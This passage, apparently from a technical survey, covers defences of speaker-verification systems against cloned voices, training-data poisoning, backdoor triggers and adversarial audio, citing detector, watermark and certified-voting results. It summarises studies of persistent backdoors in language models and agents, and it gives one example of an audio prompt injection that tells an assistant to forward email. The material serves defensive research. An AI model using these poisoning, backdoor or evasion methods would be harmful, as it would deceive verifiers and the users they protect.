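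A filter needs both a detector and a verifier. The detector alone would accept a genuine recording of Tarja Halonen under O'Brien's name, and the verifier alone would accept a clone of O'Brien. A simple way to combine them is to calibrate both scores and use the lower one, so a clip must pass both checks. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) instead tested language models that accept audio. These did little better than guessing until they were trained for the task, which closed the gap with conventional systems.

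### The ASVspoof 5 evaluation

ASVspoof, which began in 2015, is a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech. The fifth uses audiobook recordings by about 2,000 volunteers, who read at home or in an office with their own equipment. The organisers used eight methods to make the fakes for training, another eight for development and 16 more for the final test, so entrants had to detect fakes made with methods that weren't in the training data. The final test of detectors had 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fakes.

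The generators in the final test included ZMM-TTS, ToucanTTS, YourTTS, XTTS and the much older MaryTTS, along with DiffVC and two unpublished voice conversion systems. The experts who ran them could test their fakes against a verifier and several detectors, then adjust their settings, much as an adaptive attacker would. Seven of the 16 attacks also passed the fake speech through a filter designed to mislead software. The filters included Malafide, which targets detectors, and Malacopula, which targets verifiers.

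An earlier paper also called *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results. AASIST, which had done well in earlier challenges, had an equal error rate of 29.1%. The best entry trained only on the challenge's own data reached 8.6%, and the best entry allowed to use a pretrained speech network reached 2.6% by averaging six detectors.

The next table gives equal error rates for some of the attacks. The last column is for a program that only estimates how natural a clip sounds. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing.

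| Attack | Speaker verifier | AASIST detector | Naturalness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaryTTS | 49.8% | 60.0% | 13.1% |
| YourTTS | 38.4% | 32.1% | 56.0% |
| XTTS | 31.9% | 8.9% | 49.6% |
| ZMM-TTS | 44.6% | 16.4% | 43.1% |
| ZMM-TTS with Malafide | 34.3% | 50.0% | 9.2% |
| DiffVC | 10.0% | 21.0% | 9.2% |
| DiffVC with Malacopula | 29.3% | 19.5% | 0.8% |

MaryTTS joins fragments of the person's real recordings, which probably explains why the verifier did no better than chance. Listeners can hear the joins, and the two filters also damage the sound, so the naturalness estimate caught altered clips that AASIST or the verifier missed. It failed on YourTTS and XTTS, which sound natural, but it could be a useful addition to a detector.

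A second 2026 paper by Wang, Delgado and colleagues, again called *ASVspoof 5*, analyses the entries in more detail. It measures errors by a cost:

$$\text{cost}=1.9\,P_{\text{rejected}}+P_{\text{accepted}}$$

Here P_rejected is the share of genuine clips that the detector rejects, and P_accepted is the share of fakes that it accepts. A perfect detector has a cost of 0, and one that accepts everything has a cost of 1.

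Compression made detection harder, especially with Encodec, which uses a neural network to compress sound. Among the better half of entries that used outside training data, the median cost was 0.26 for Encodec and below 0.2 for the other kinds of compression. Pretrained networks helped a lot with MaryTTS, making it one of the easiest attacks to detect, while YourTTS was the hardest.

These costs assume the best possible threshold, which a developer can't know in advance. The organisers also tried a fixed threshold of −ln 1.9, or about −0.64, which is correct for calibrated scores. The winning entry gave every clip a score between 0 and 1, so at that threshold it would have accepted every fake. Converting each score y to ln(y/(1 − y)) fixed most of the problem. A developer who chooses a detector by its equal error rate alone could easily miss this problem.

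A separate part of the challenge tested the combined decision, with a cost that also counts human impostors:

$$\text{cost}=1.58\,P_{\text{rejected}}+0.16\,P_{\text{impostor}}+0.84\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

P_rejected is now the share of genuine clips of the right person that the system rejects, and the other two terms are the shares of impostors and fakes that it accepts. The verifier alone had a cost of 0.69. Adding AASIST lowered the cost only to 0.68 because AASIST missed so many fakes. The best entry combined one verifier with 12 detectors and reached 0.08.

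More recent systems still detect fakes from some generators much less reliably than fakes from others. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall equal error rate of 3.6% for detecting fakes. The rate was 0.5% for XTTS and 7.7% for YourTTS, but it varied only from 2.9% to 4.5% across types of compression.

### Results on recordings from elsewhere

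After the challenge, the organisers invited the five best teams that could use outside data to test the same detectors on other collections, and four accepted. Each test had 3,000 genuine clips and 3,000 fakes.

| Collection | Source of the fakes | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | The generators described above | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | Early text-to-speech and voice conversion | 10.4% to 12.3% |
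| ASVspoof 2019 | Includes neural systems such as WaveNet and Tacotron | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone calls | Varied systems, sent over phone networks | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | Varied systems, with media compression | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | Unknown software; clips of 58 public figures found online | 6.9% to 14.7% |

Many of these fakes are older than those in ASVspoof 5, so better generators can't be the whole explanation. The older ASVspoof collections used studio recordings of about 100 people, which sound quite different from audiobooks read at home. A detector may learn features of one collection instead of general signs of synthesis. In some earlier collections, a detector could identify fakes by the length of silence at the start or end of a clip.

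More varied training data improves detection on some collections of recordings but not others. Wang and colleagues trained another detector on several combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 collections. With the best combination, the equal error rate was 12.7% for all 14 together, but 2.0% on In-the-Wild and 25.9% on Codecfake, a collection of speech made with neural codecs. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that adding ASVspoof 5 to the training data improved results on some collections and worsened them on others.

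Detectors also make more errors on speech from newer generators. Hong and colleagues tested their best detector on eight text-to-speech systems that were not in its training data, most of them closed products or available only as demonstrations. The equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 24.84%. The test used only 157 genuine clips and 169 fakes, so the true rate could be from about 18% to 32%, which is still far above 0.83%.

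Fakes in circulation are even harder to detect. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of fakes that people shared on social media or submitted to detection websites in 2024, so it covers whatever generators their makers used. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that audio detectors lost about half of their AUC on it compared with earlier tests. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. Guessing gives 0.5, so a detector that lost half of a near-perfect score would do no better than guessing. The paper adds that the collection has no fakes from the newer generators Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS.

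*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that this problem is permanent. New generators, microphones and types of compression multiply faster than anyone can collect examples of every combination, and real and fake speech overlap more as generators improve. The ImageCLEF 2026 contest, described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), tested detectors under these conditions. Some teams made fakes of 16 people and were scored partly on how well the fakes evaded detectors. Teams that built detectors didn't know in advance which generators the others would use.

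Suppose an attacker adds 182 clones to O'Brien's 182 genuine clips in a dataset the size of VoxCeleb2. At the laboratory error rate of 2.6%, a detector would flag about 177 of the clones and 28,000 genuine clips across the dataset. At the 24.8% error rate found outside the laboratory, it would flag about 137 clones and 271,000 genuine clips, too many to discard. Counting flags by name could still expose the attack, because O'Brien's name would have about 182, compared with 45 for an average name. However, this assumes that the detector misses clones at random. If the attacker made all the clones with one generator that the detector doesn't recognise, nearly all of them could pass.

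### Watermarks in generated speech

A company that sells synthetic speech can make it easier to identify by adding a watermark, a pattern too faint for listeners to notice that matching software can find. Suppose the pattern contains 32 bits (ones and zeros), and the software reports a watermark if it reads at least 28 of them correctly. Bits read from an unmarked recording are random, so the chance of a false report is

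$$\sum_{k=28}^{32}\binom{32}{k}\frac{1}{2^{32}}\approx 0.00001$$

or about 1 in 100,000. Compression makes some bits unreadable. If each bit independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the software still finds the watermark in 79% of marked clips. If the chance is 25%, it finds only 7%.

These figures are only an example, since some watermarks survive better than others. A developer who relies on a watermark should mark some test clips, compress them with MP3, a phone codec and a neural codec such as Encodec, and count how many marks are still detectable. Neural codecs are a demanding test because they rebuild the sound from a short description, which may leave out details that listeners can't hear, including the watermark. The developer should also play the clips through a loudspeaker and record them again, since echoes and small changes in timing can make the watermark unreadable.

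If the software finds a watermark, the clip has probably passed through a generator that adds it. The watermark doesn't show who made the clip or whether the person whose voice it uses agreed to it. Someone who can add the same watermark to genuine speech could also get O'Brien's real clips thrown out.

A missing watermark is very weak evidence that a clip is genuine, because an attacker can choose a generator that doesn't add one. Suppose 1% of clips are clones, 30% of the clones were originally watermarked, and 70% of those watermarks survive. Finding no watermark then lowers the chance that a clip is a clone from 1% to only 0.79%.

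### Altered recordings that aren't attacks

Some people have good reasons to use an artificial voice. A person who can no longer speak may use a speech aid that imitates their old voice. A detector that flags a recording of this voice as synthetic is right, but a label naming the person as the speaker is arguably also true, because they chose the words.

Recordings altered for legitimate reasons can also fail these checks. A clinic might use voice conversion to hide a patient's identity before sharing an interview. The detector may flag the new voice as synthetic, and the verifier will reject it if the label still refers to the patient. Giving the artificial voice its own label, separate from the patient's identity, would prevent that rejection.

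Ordinary processing can also make genuine speech look fake. Wang and colleagues warn that neural codecs leave traces similar to those of speech generators, and noise-removal software may do the same. A genuine phone call that has passed through both could get a suspicious score.

Other people alter their recordings to prevent cloning. Protective perturbation adds small changes δ to a recording x so that a cloning system G produces the wrong voice. In general form, the software looks for

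$$\max_{\delta}\ d\big(f(G(x+\delta)),\,f(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

where f computes a speaker embedding, d measures the distance between two embeddings, and ε keeps the changes small enough that the recording still sounds natural. (Attackers can use similar small changes against a model in use, which a later section covers.)

*SafeSpeech* (2025) describes a version designed mainly to disrupt a generator that trains on the protected recordings. It also made zero-shot clones from TorToise-TTS, XTTS, OpenVoice, FishSpeech and F5-TTS match the original voice less closely, although its design didn't use any of these systems. *CloneShield* (2025) targets zero-shot cloning directly, but its tests mostly used public text-to-speech systems and didn't cover real-time cloning.

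A filter can flag a protected recording as the clean-label poison described earlier, even though the speaker altered the recording to protect their own voice. A developer of voice cloning software who removes these changes as noise also removes the speaker's protection.

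## Training so that missed examples do less harm

Every filter misses some planted recordings, but the developer can limit the harm they do by training the network differently. One method comes with a mathematical guarantee, and several others need less computation but lack one.

### Separate models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed dividing the training data into parts that share no examples and training a separate model on each. The models then vote on every new input. A planted example falls into only one part, so it can change only one model's vote.

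The part each example goes into must depend only on that example. A developer could compute a hash of each recording, divide it by 50 and use the remainder to choose one of 50 parts. Dealing out the recordings in list order wouldn't work, because a clip inserted at the top would move every later clip to a different part and could change all 50 models. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

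Suppose 34 of the 50 models identify a clip as Conan O'Brien, 10 as Tarja Halonen and 6 as other people. An attacker who turns one vote for O'Brien into a vote for Halonen narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of inserted examples that can't change the answer is

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it wouldn't. The half-brackets mean rounding down. Here ρ is 11 if Halonen would win a tie and 12 if O'Brien would. After eleven changed votes, O'Brien still leads by 23 to 21.

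A changed label counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because some rules for assigning clips to parts would move the relabelled clip to another part. Eleven insertions therefore correspond to only five changed labels. If the rule ignores labels, the clip stays in the same part, so each false label affects one model.

### What the certificate promises

The number ρ is called a certificate. The developer calculates it from the votes alone, without knowing which examples are planted or how the attack works, so it also covers unknown triggers and poisoned examples with correct labels. It guarantees that the models would have given the same answer without the planted examples, but that answer may still be wrong.

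Each certificate applies to one input and holds only if the attacker planted no more than ρ examples. If the attacker planted 30, a lead of 34 to 10 doesn't guarantee the prediction, because up to 30 of the winning votes could come from poisoned models.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, add that the protection extends to backdoors only if the trigger doesn't work on models trained on clean data. A cloned voice that deceives clean models will also be accepted when the models vote. The guarantee also fails if all 50 models start from one pretrained speech network and the attacker has poisoned that network's data.

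### What dividing the data costs

Each model learns from less data, so it makes more mistakes. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on three sets of images. The last column is the number of inserted or deleted training images that the method could tolerate for at least half of the test images.

| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
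| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

With k models, the certificate cannot exceed k/2, so a large certificate requires many models. But adding models can also reduce certificates, as it did for the traffic signs and photographs, because weaker models disagree more and the winning label's lead shrinks.

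Wang and Feizi tested the method on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single model to 35.9% with three models and 18.3% with 16. They made each model narrower as the number of models rose, so training 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. But classifying the 50,000 test images took 119 seconds with 16 models, compared with 15 seconds with one, because every model has to process every image.

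Their photographs had about 1,280 examples per category, while VoxCeleb2 has about 182 clips per speaker. If a developer divided VoxCeleb2 among 50 models, each would get between three and four clips of an average speaker. Even if every speaker had exactly 182 clips, each model would by chance get none from about 150 of the 5,994 speakers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar problem with data that has few labels. In practice, that data could be divided into only about ten parts when both the labels and the links between items could be poisoned, and the simple version of the method could guarantee almost nothing against even one change.

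Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the usable number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs. A developer can find the second number with little compute by training one model on a small fraction of the data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve. If the conjecture is right, deep partition aggregation is within a constant factor of that limit when its models learn from as few examples as possible. In that case, a network that learns a voice from fewer clips might help more than a better way of counting the models' votes.

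Verification should degrade less than identification, because a verifier can compare voices that weren't in its training data. Each of the 50 models could therefore vote to accept or reject a bank customer without having trained on that customer's clips. None of the experiments described here tested this.

Levine and Feizi also offer a version that defends against attackers who can change labels but not recordings. Each model learns from all the examples without their labels, then from the labels in its own part of the data. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy and, for at least half of the test images, tolerated 392 changed training labels. This version suits a developer worried about an intruder who swaps labels in storage, but it doesn't protect against outsiders who add recordings.

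### Certified numbers and real attacks

For difficult tasks, most certificates cover fewer altered examples than known attacks use. Fortier and colleagues altered 1,062 recordings to attack one speaker. Guaranteeing an answer against that many changes would require at least 2,124 models, even if each altered recording counted as only one change. Dividing their 124,459 training recordings among those models would leave each with about 59 recordings from which to learn nearly 6,000 voices.

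Voting can still help when the planted examples exceed the certified number, because one planted example is rarely enough to change a real model. Wang and Feizi put a black square on some training images and changed their labels to one target category. With 32 altered images, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time against a single model and 22.5% against a vote of 16 models. With 1,281 altered images, it succeeded 99% of the time against both. A one-pixel trigger was harder to learn, and with 1,281 altered images it worked 67.4% of the time against a single model and 1.9% against a vote of seven.

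Wang and Feizi explain that many attacks become weaker when the training set shrinks, even if the poisoned share stays the same. Each model in the vote gets the same percentage of planted examples as a single model would, but far fewer of them. This fits experiments Anthropic describes, in which 250 planted documents worked and 100 didn't, whatever the size of the dataset.

### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

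Two earlier improvements kept the basic design. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several overlapping parts, which requires more models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading answers. In the O'Brien example, the six models that chose other people would now have to choose between him and Halonen. If five of them preferred O'Brien, his lead would grow to 39 to 11. The certificate grows by less than this lead suggests, because an attacker can also interfere with the first round. Adding the run-off to Finite Aggregation gave an increase of up to 4.8 percentage points in the share of test images that were both correct and certified.

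All these methods assume that one false label can completely control a model. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculated how many false labels each model could withstand. In one test on CIFAR-10, a vote among ten models tolerated a median of 219 changed labels, while a vote among 1,000 models tolerated 173. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data did better than a vote. These results cast doubt on the need for so many models, but the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it covers false labels, not altered or added recordings.

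In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended certificates to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a small language model, trained each copy on its 100 examples, and had the copies vote on which tool to use. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change about 249 examples to make a particular wrong tool win the vote. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. On one graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. The guarantee covers only the 50,000 examples, not the data that the original model learned from.

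They also measured a real attack on training data made up of pairs of answers ranked by preference. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models.

Other researchers add random noise instead of relying only on fixed parts. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train models on random samples of the data, with noise added to the examples and labels. Their method can account for how many examples an attacker alters, how much each one changes, and whether the input given to the trained model also changes. But it assumes that the attacker replaces existing examples and can't insert new ones, so it doesn't cover a volunteer who uploads extra clips. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual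 Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers insertions, as well as changes to both training data and inputs, but its tests used only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

### Limits on each contributor

A simpler measure is to cap how many clips one account can supply. To avoid discarding the extra clips, the developer can keep them all and reduce their weight in training:

$$w_i=\min\left(1,\frac{m}{n_i}\right)$$

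Here n_i is the number of clips from the account that supplied clip i, and m is the cap. If an attacker submits 182 false clips of O'Brien from one account and m is 20, the clips together count as 20. If O'Brien's 182 genuine clips come from accounts that each supplied at most 20, the false share falls from half to about 10%. If all the genuine clips also came from a single account, the cap would reduce both groups to 20 and the false share would stay at half.

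Wang and Feizi's results for single models suggest that a cap on clips per account would help more against some triggers than others. The one-pixel trigger worked 67.4% of the time with 1,281 altered images but only 0.5% with 384. The large square worked 70.3% of the time with just 32, so only a very strict cap could stop it. An attacker could also get past a cap of 20 by using ten accounts with 20 clips each.

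Contributor records can also strengthen the vote. Levine and Feizi allow any fixed rule for dividing the data, so the developer can divide it by account number instead of by recording, which sends all clips from one account to the same model. A lead of 34 to 10 would then survive eleven dishonest accounts, however many clips each one supplied. Grouping by website owner or payment details would make it harder for an attacker to gain influence by opening more accounts.

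This arrangement works poorly for datasets such as Common Voice, where most volunteers record only themselves. One model would get all of a speaker's clips and the other 49 would get none. Those 49 couldn't identify that speaker, though they could still learn to verify voices in general. Wang and Feizi also mention an existing method that groups data by date, which limits brief attacks. It might help against someone who buys an expired domain and loses it a year later.

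### Limits on each example's gradient

A mislabelled clip can have a large gradient, meaning that it pushes the network's parameters further than an ordinary clip. The developer can shorten any gradient that exceeds a limit C. DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy, does this and adds random noise z:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+z\right)$$

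B is the number of clips in a batch and g_i is the gradient of clip i. If most gradients have a length of 1 and the gradient of Halonen's misfiled clip has a length of 10, limiting each gradient's length to 1 reduces that clip's influence by 90%. A clip of O'Brien whispering may also have a large gradient, so the limit can slow learning from unusual but genuine speech. Sub-centre loss also reduces the influence of scattered wrong labels, through a different mechanism.

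The limit protects much less against many clips that push in the same direction. In the simplest form of the privacy guarantee, adding one clip changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so k clips can change it by a factor of e^(kε). If ε is 0.1, the factor is 2.7 for ten clips and about 80 million for 182, which is too large to guarantee anything. More careful calculations give smaller factors, but the protection still weakens as k grows. The developer could instead limit the combined gradient of all clips from one account.

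*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculated how far poisoning could lower the accuracy of a medical image classifier. The guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning only at about 600 false labels per batch of 6,000. Changing the gradient limit could raise the guaranteed accuracy, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy.

### Further training on clean data

A developer with some trusted recordings can train the finished network further on only those recordings. If the problem is ordinary mislabelling, trusted clips of O'Brien directly contradict the false ones. A backdoor is harder to remove, because clean clips don't contain the trigger and may leave the network's response to it almost unchanged. Earlier sections described one backdoor that clean training weakened and others that survived it.

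More recent experiments also gave mixed results. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), 5,000 steps of clean training on a robot-control model lowered an attack's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%. The robot's success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so general damage to the model probably caused part of the drop in attack success. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% in one test and 100% in another after training on thousands of clean examples. The backdoors in those models were unusually strong, since 25% to 50% of the earlier training data was poisoned.

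Clean data can even preserve a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested an attack designed to survive further fine-tuning. Training one model on unrelated tasks reduced the attack's success rate to 67% but also made the model worse at its original task. When the researchers mixed in clean examples of the original task to prevent this decline, the attack's success rate returned to 100%.

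Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers on clean data, may work better. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), it reduced the success rate of ordinary backdoors from nearly 100% to almost zero, but a backdoor that relied on patterns found in ordinary images survived. Distillation might therefore remove a backdoor triggered by a faint keyboard click if the clean recordings contain no such clicks, but it might not remove one triggered by common features of speech.

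### Comparison with stricter filtering

| Measure | Main cost | Most useful against | Least useful against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filtering | Lost good clips, more listening | Poison that a check can recognise | Attackers who design clips to pass |
| Voting | Lower accuracy, slower answers | A few planted examples of any kind | Large attacks |
| Contributor caps | Less influence for honest people who supply many clips | Bulk submissions from a few accounts | Attackers with many accounts |
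| Gradient limits | Slower training, slower learning of unusual speech | Scattered wrong labels | Many clips with one purpose |
| Further clean training | Collecting trusted recordings | Weak backdoors | Backdoors designed to last |

Stricter filtering usually sacrifices much less than voting. In the earlier example with two voice checks, discarding every clip that failed either check lost about 2% of the good data. Dividing Wang and Feizi's photographs among three models lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, and a vote among three models can guarantee an answer against at most one inserted image. Voting makes more sense for a task with plenty of data per category and few decisions to make, or where the developer expects poison that no available check can detect. Contributor caps take little effort if the provenance records already exist, so a developer can use them alongside any filter.

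Some filters can undermine the certificate when a developer combines filtering with voting. Comparing each clip with a trusted recording doesn't affect the certificate, because a planted clip can't change the decision about any other clip. A centroid filter can undermine it, because one planted clip shifts the centroid for its name. That may change which genuine clips the filter removes from several parts of the data, and so change several votes. Running the centroid filter separately within each part avoids this, but each part may then have too few clips per speaker for the filter to work.

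## Screening audio that arrives while the model is in use

The defences so far protect the data a model learns from. A finished model also receives new recordings from callers, users and websites, and the software often has only a second or two to accept or reject each one. Cloned voices are one danger at this stage, and the detectors described earlier apply to them. Three other problems need their own defences:

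- An impostor slightly alters a recording of their own voice. It still sounds like the impostor to a listener, but a bank's speaker verifier accepts it as Conan O'Brien.
- A user asks an assistant to summarise a recording, and the recording contains an instruction that the user didn't give, such as to forward their email.
- Someone has planted a backdoor in a speech model, and O'Brien sets it off just by talking.

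### Small changes that mislead a speaker verifier

Researchers call the impostor's altered recording an adversarial example. The attacker looks for a quiet change δ to a recording x such that

$$\text{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\,r\big)\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here f computes a speaker embedding, r is the customer's stored voiceprint, τ is the bank's threshold, and ε limits how loud the change can be. An attacker with a copy of the bank's network can calculate which changes raise the score. Other attackers have to submit many versions and compare the results, or design the change on a similar network.

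Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, measured how adversarial changes to audio affect the speaker verifier ECAPA-TDNN. Its equal error rate was 1.25% on unaltered clips. When an attacker with a copy of the network refined each change 50 times, the rate rose to 69.35%, and after 200 refinements it was about 81%. A rate above 50% means that impostors mostly scored higher than genuine speakers. On average, the changes had less than a thousandth of the power of the speech. Another attack, which used only the verifier's scores, succeeded 76.6% of the time, with changes about three times as powerful.

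### Training a detector on altered clips

The most direct defence is to train a network to recognise altered clips. *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage detector. First, a denoiser estimates the unaltered audio. Subtracting this estimate from the clip leaves an estimate of the change, which a classifier uses to decide whether the clip is an attack.

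The detector's training set contained about 190,000 altered clips and 108,000 unaltered ones from VoxCeleb2. The altered clips came from eight versions of three standard attacks, all designed to mislead one speaker network. The detector had an AUC of 0.982 and an equal error rate of 6.34%. With attacks on four different speaker networks, the AUC was 0.961 and the equal error rate was 8.89%.

An attacker may use a method that the detector wasn't trained on. Joshi and colleagues tested this case by leaving one of four attacks out of training at a time and measuring how well the detector recognised it. The AUC was between 0.956 and 0.983 for three of the attacks but 0.916 for the fourth, which had an equal error rate of 14.68%. They state in their abstract that performance on unknown attacks falls by no more than 0.03, but 0.916 is 0.045 below the AUC of the detector trained on all four.

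They also trained a classifier to identify which of the four speaker networks an altered clip was designed to mislead. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This could help an investigator, because a clip designed for the bank's own network suggests that the attacker has a copy of that network.

The detector raises too many false alarms to reject calls on its own. If attacks were rare, nearly all the calls it flagged would be from honest callers. The attacks in the test were also not designed to evade the detector, and they only had to make the network name any wrong person rather than a particular customer.

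### Distorting a clip and scoring it again

An attacker tunes an adversarial example so precisely that a little extra distortion often spoils it, while genuine speech is less sensitive to it. *FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that relies on this difference and doesn't need examples of attacks.

The software makes eight distorted copies of each clip using six kinds of distortion: added noise, echo, compression, coarser rounding of the sound values, missing moments and missing frequencies. The speaker verifier scores every copy, and the software calculates how far each score differs from the original:

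$$d_i=s(x_i)-s(x)$$

Here x is the original clip, x_i is a distorted copy, and s is the verifier's similarity score. A classifier trained on 700 genuine clips learns how much these differences normally vary and flags clips whose differences fall outside that range.

Wang and colleagues chose the distortions by testing 15 kinds. Noise lowered the similarity scores of altered clips by 0.68 more than those of genuine clips. When the researchers redesigned the altered clips to survive noise, the gap was still 0.59. Other distortions were much easier to defeat. Smoothing the sound gave a gap of 0.43 at first, but when altered clips were designed to survive smoothing, their scores fell less than those of genuine speech.

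The paper's main result is 98.7% accuracy on attacks, but this figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. The detector itself flagged 86% to 94% of altered clips, depending on the recognition task, and wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of genuine clips. The reported running time of 3.4 milliseconds seems to cover only making the copies and reaching a decision, not the verifier's scoring of eight extra clips.

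An attacker who knew every detail of FraudWhistler could defeat it about 75% of the time by making louder changes, with roughly a thirtieth of the power of the speech. Wang and colleagues argue that people would notice such changes. When they asked 31 volunteers to identify altered clips, the software did better than the volunteers on quieter changes and worse on louder ones. At the loudness where they did equally well, both were right 84% of the time. People can't provide this check on an automated phone line, where nobody is listening.

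### Finding triggers by their stability

FraudWhistler adapts an older idea, but the best-known early version, STRIP, relies on the opposite sign. Gao and colleagues introduced STRIP in 2019 to detect inputs that set off a backdoor. Mixing other sounds into a normal call will often change the network's answer. If the call contains a trigger, such as the keyboard click in the earlier example, the network may keep naming the targeted customer however much the rest of the sound changes.

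STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when the network is confident:

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}\right)$$

N is the number of distorted copies, M is the number of possible answers, and p_{n,i} is the probability the network gives to answer i for copy n. H is 0 if every copy has one answer with probability 1, and H is 1 if every copy has two answers with probability 0.5 each. The software flags a clip if H is unusually low.

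Xin and Lv adapted STRIP for speech in SpeechGuard. STRIP adds sounds regardless of how loud the original clip is, so the added sound can drown out a quiet clip and barely affect a loud one. SpeechGuard adjusts the volume so the clip always has ten times the power of the added sound. The developer needs only some clean recordings, which they use to set the threshold.

Xin and Lv tested SpeechGuard on networks that recognise ten spoken commands or digits. They had planted backdoors in these networks with three triggers: random noise, a whistle and a 6 kHz tone. (Most people can hear 6 kHz, although the paper calls the tone ultrasonic.) SpeechGuard missed between 0% and 16.1% of the clips with triggers when the threshold rejected 1% of clean clips, and between 0% and 10% when it rejected 5%.

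SpeechGuard then tries to repair the flagged clips instead of rejecting them. A second network examines which frequencies are present at each moment and removes those that seem to belong to the trigger. This lowered the triggers' success rate from at least 98% to below 10% in every test. The speech network recognised 86% to 95% of the repaired words when the trigger was a whistle or a tone, but only 61% to 87% when it was random noise, which overlaps more with speech. Repair also lowered accuracy on clean clips flagged by mistake, from 97% to 60% in the worst case.

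These tests covered word recognition but not speaker recognition, and they didn't include an attacker trying to evade SpeechGuard. An attacker who knew about SpeechGuard could train a backdoor to respond only when the trigger is undisturbed, so that disturbing the audio would change the network's answer as much as it does for clean speech.

Wang and colleagues suggest that FraudWhistler might also detect backdoor triggers, because its distortions would disturb them. The SpeechGuard results make this doubtful, since SpeechGuard works only because triggers survive strong disturbance. A system exposed to both kinds of attack would need to check whether disturbing the audio changes the scores too much or the answers too little.

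### Cleaning every clip before it reaches the verifier

Another approach, called purification, processes every clip to destroy adversarial changes, whether or not the clip looks suspicious. Some purifiers use a diffusion model, which adds noise to the clip and then removes the noise in small steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's change too.

Bai and colleagues tested which half of this process does the work. With AudioPure, an existing diffusion purifier, the equal error rate on altered clips fell from 69.35% to 3.85%. When they added the noise and skipped its removal, the rate was 4.05%. Nearly all the protection came from the noise, so they designed a purifier that adds noise but doesn't have to remove it:

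$$\hat x=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\;n(x)$$

Here x is the incoming clip, n(x) is the added noise, and a sets the balance between them. At the default setting a is 0.9999, so the noise has a weight of 0.01. Part of the noise is random and part comes from a network called PnP. PnP was trained on pairs of altered and unaltered clips and rewarded when the speaker embedding of the processed clip stayed close to that of the original speech.

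The table gives equal error rates for ECAPA-TDNN. The attacker designed the altered clips in the third column without taking the purifier into account. For the last column, the attacker had a complete copy of the purifier.

| Purifier | Unaltered clips | Altered clips | Altered clips, attacker has the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Plain random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
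| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
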